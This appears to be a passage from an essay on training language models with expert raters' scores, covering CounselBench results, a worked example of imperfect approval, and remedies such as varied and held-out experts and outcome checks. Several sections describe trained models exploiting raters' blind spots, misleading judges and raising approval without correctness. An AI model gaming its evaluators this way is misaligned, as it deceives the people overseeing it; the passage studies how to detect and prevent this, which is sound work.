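*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of judgement from the 100 mental health professionals mentioned earlier. They gave Llama 3.3 the highest overall rating, 4.29 out of 5, but in 14% of their judgements of its answers they flagged advice that only a licensed professional should give. The figure was 7% for GPT-4 and 8% for Gemini, which both had overall ratings of about 3.3. Such advice doesn't by itself explain Llama's high rating, since answers by online human therapists had the most flags, at 17%, and the lowest rating. But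 a reward model trained only on the overall ratings would still learn to favour answers like Llama's, along with their faults.

How much time experts spend on each answer depends partly on money. The answer key for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so unhurried people can produce a much better signal than hurried ones. But paying experts doesn't ensure that they take their time. The professionals in *CounselBench* spent a median of 82 minutes on 20 answers, about four minutes each, including writing reasons for several of their ratings. Those who took longer marked more sentences as medical advice, perhaps because the extra time let them find more, or because marking more sentences took longer.

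The premise about training is harder to judge. Suppose an expert approves every sound answer and catches 95% of the flawed ones, and her approval is the reward. Sound answers and undetected flawed ones then get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. If training removed every answer she rejects, the share of remaining answers that are sound would depend on how often the starting model gets the question right.

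| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers from the starting model | 80% | 1% |
| Flawed answers that the expert catches | 19% | 94% |
| Flawed answers that she misses | 1% | 5% |
| Flawed answers after training | 1.2% | 83% |

An imperfect expert is good enough for the easy question, where training reduces the share of flawed answers from 20% to about 1%. On the hard question, training reduces that share only from 99% to 83%, while the share of answers she approves rises from 6% to 100%. She is as accurate as before, but she can't see any of the remaining flaws, so the model appears from her scores to have mastered the subject. Wen and colleagues similarly found that approval rose while correctness hardly changed.

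The expert's scoring could be worse than in the example. If she also gives half a point for confidence, confident answers whose flaws she misses can score higher than sound but less confident ones, and training will favour them even on easy questions. Random mistakes would do less harm, but if she has a consistent weakness, such as never reading the methods section of a trial, the policy can learn to exploit it.

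Expert scores are therefore safest for questions within the expert's field that the model can already often answer well, and least safe for difficult questions, where developers have the most reason to want experts. None of these experiments trained a policy on specialists' scores and then checked its answers against an independent measure of quality, so nobody knows how large the remaining problem is.

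### Scorers from several schools

Adding experts helps if they don't share a weakness. In the confident-tone example, the flawed answer wins only when the expert adds more than 0.4 points per unit of tone. If one expert adds 0.5 and a second adds 0.1, the average is 0.3, and the careful answer wins by 7.0 to 6.5 even though both experts are biased. If every expert adds 0.5, the flawed answer wins however many experts the developer hires.

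A developer should therefore recruit experts who differ from one another. An epidemiologist adds more to an oncologist's scores than a second oncologist does. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-paid annotators or jury learning, a method for combining the judgements of people who disagree, but they tested neither. Recruiting varied experts does less to correct a taste that most people share, and it doesn't help when the experts are short of time.

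When experts belong to different schools of thought, averaging their scores may be the wrong aim, as the psychiatrists' scores for disclaimers showed. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers propose modelling each clinical approach separately and using each where it fits best.

### Experts who never supply training scores

A developer can also keep some experts out of training and have them score answers from the starting model and the trained model without knowing which is which. If the training experts' average score rises by 1.5 points and the held-out experts' average rises by only 0.4, much of the gain probably reflects the training experts' particular tastes. The comparison stops working if the developer repeatedly adjusts training to please the held-out experts, so the developer needs to replace them from time to time.

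Held-out experts need something that the training experts lack, such as an hour per answer, knowledge of another field or different instructions. In the rubric experiments, for example, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. It isn't enough that the held-out experts didn't supply the training scores. The people who judged the reading answers had supplied none of the votes in Chatbot Arena, but a policy trained on those votes still misled them because they shared the voters' weaknesses. The problem appeared only when the answers were checked against the answer key.

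The developer also has to act on what held-out experts find. OpenAI's testers were in effect such experts, but the company released the model despite their doubts because its test results were good. It has since promised to block a release over such doubts even when the test results are good. Such a rule is easier to follow if the developer decides in advance how much disagreement should stop a release.

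### Checks against what happens later

The best evidence about advice to the woman on warfarin would be whether her knee improved and whether she bled. Those outcomes don't depend on an expert's school of medicine or preference for confident answers, but they take time to observe and are hard to interpret. If 2% of patients bled after one kind of answer and 1% after another, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of those patients would also ignore the advice.

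Later outcomes are therefore more useful for checking a sample of scores than for training on every answer. A developer could check whether answers that experts scored 8 led to better results than answers they scored 6. Where no such evidence exists, the developer can use tasks with an answer key instead. If experts approve the model's wrong answers more often after it has been trained on those tasks, the developer has reason to doubt their approval on tasks without an answer key.

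### Tools and recorded disagreement

Software can partly make up for an expert's lack of time. Wen and colleagues list several tools, including models that criticise an answer, generate tests for a program, split a task into smaller parts or argue opposite sides before a human judge. They point out that most studies of such tools haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

A tool has to direct the expert to something she wouldn't have checked. The people who judged the programs could already write and run tests, but their tests were simple, and the trained model's programs passed them. A tool that supplied unusual inputs might have exposed the faults. Similarly, a program that opened the trial of the anti-inflammatory gel and highlighted its list of excluded patients would give the physician what she needs in seconds. Model critics can also miss problems. The model judges in *CounselBench*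 overrated the models' answers and overlooked safety problems that the professionals had flagged.

Asking experts to check an answer for specific errors before they give an overall score may help too. In the tone study's data, people who did this gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues present this as a bias, because the checklist influenced the score. But it could be an easy improvement for a developer who worries that experts reward polish, as long as the checklist covers the errors that matter.

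The psychiatrists' study recommends reporting disagreement instead of averaging it, but that can't reveal a taste that all the experts share. The professionals in *CounselBench* agreed closely on overall quality, with an alpha of 0.82, whereas the three psychiatrists' alphas were mostly near zero. But the professionals compared four answers side by side, and those answers differed widely in quality, so the closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean the professionals' standards were sounder.
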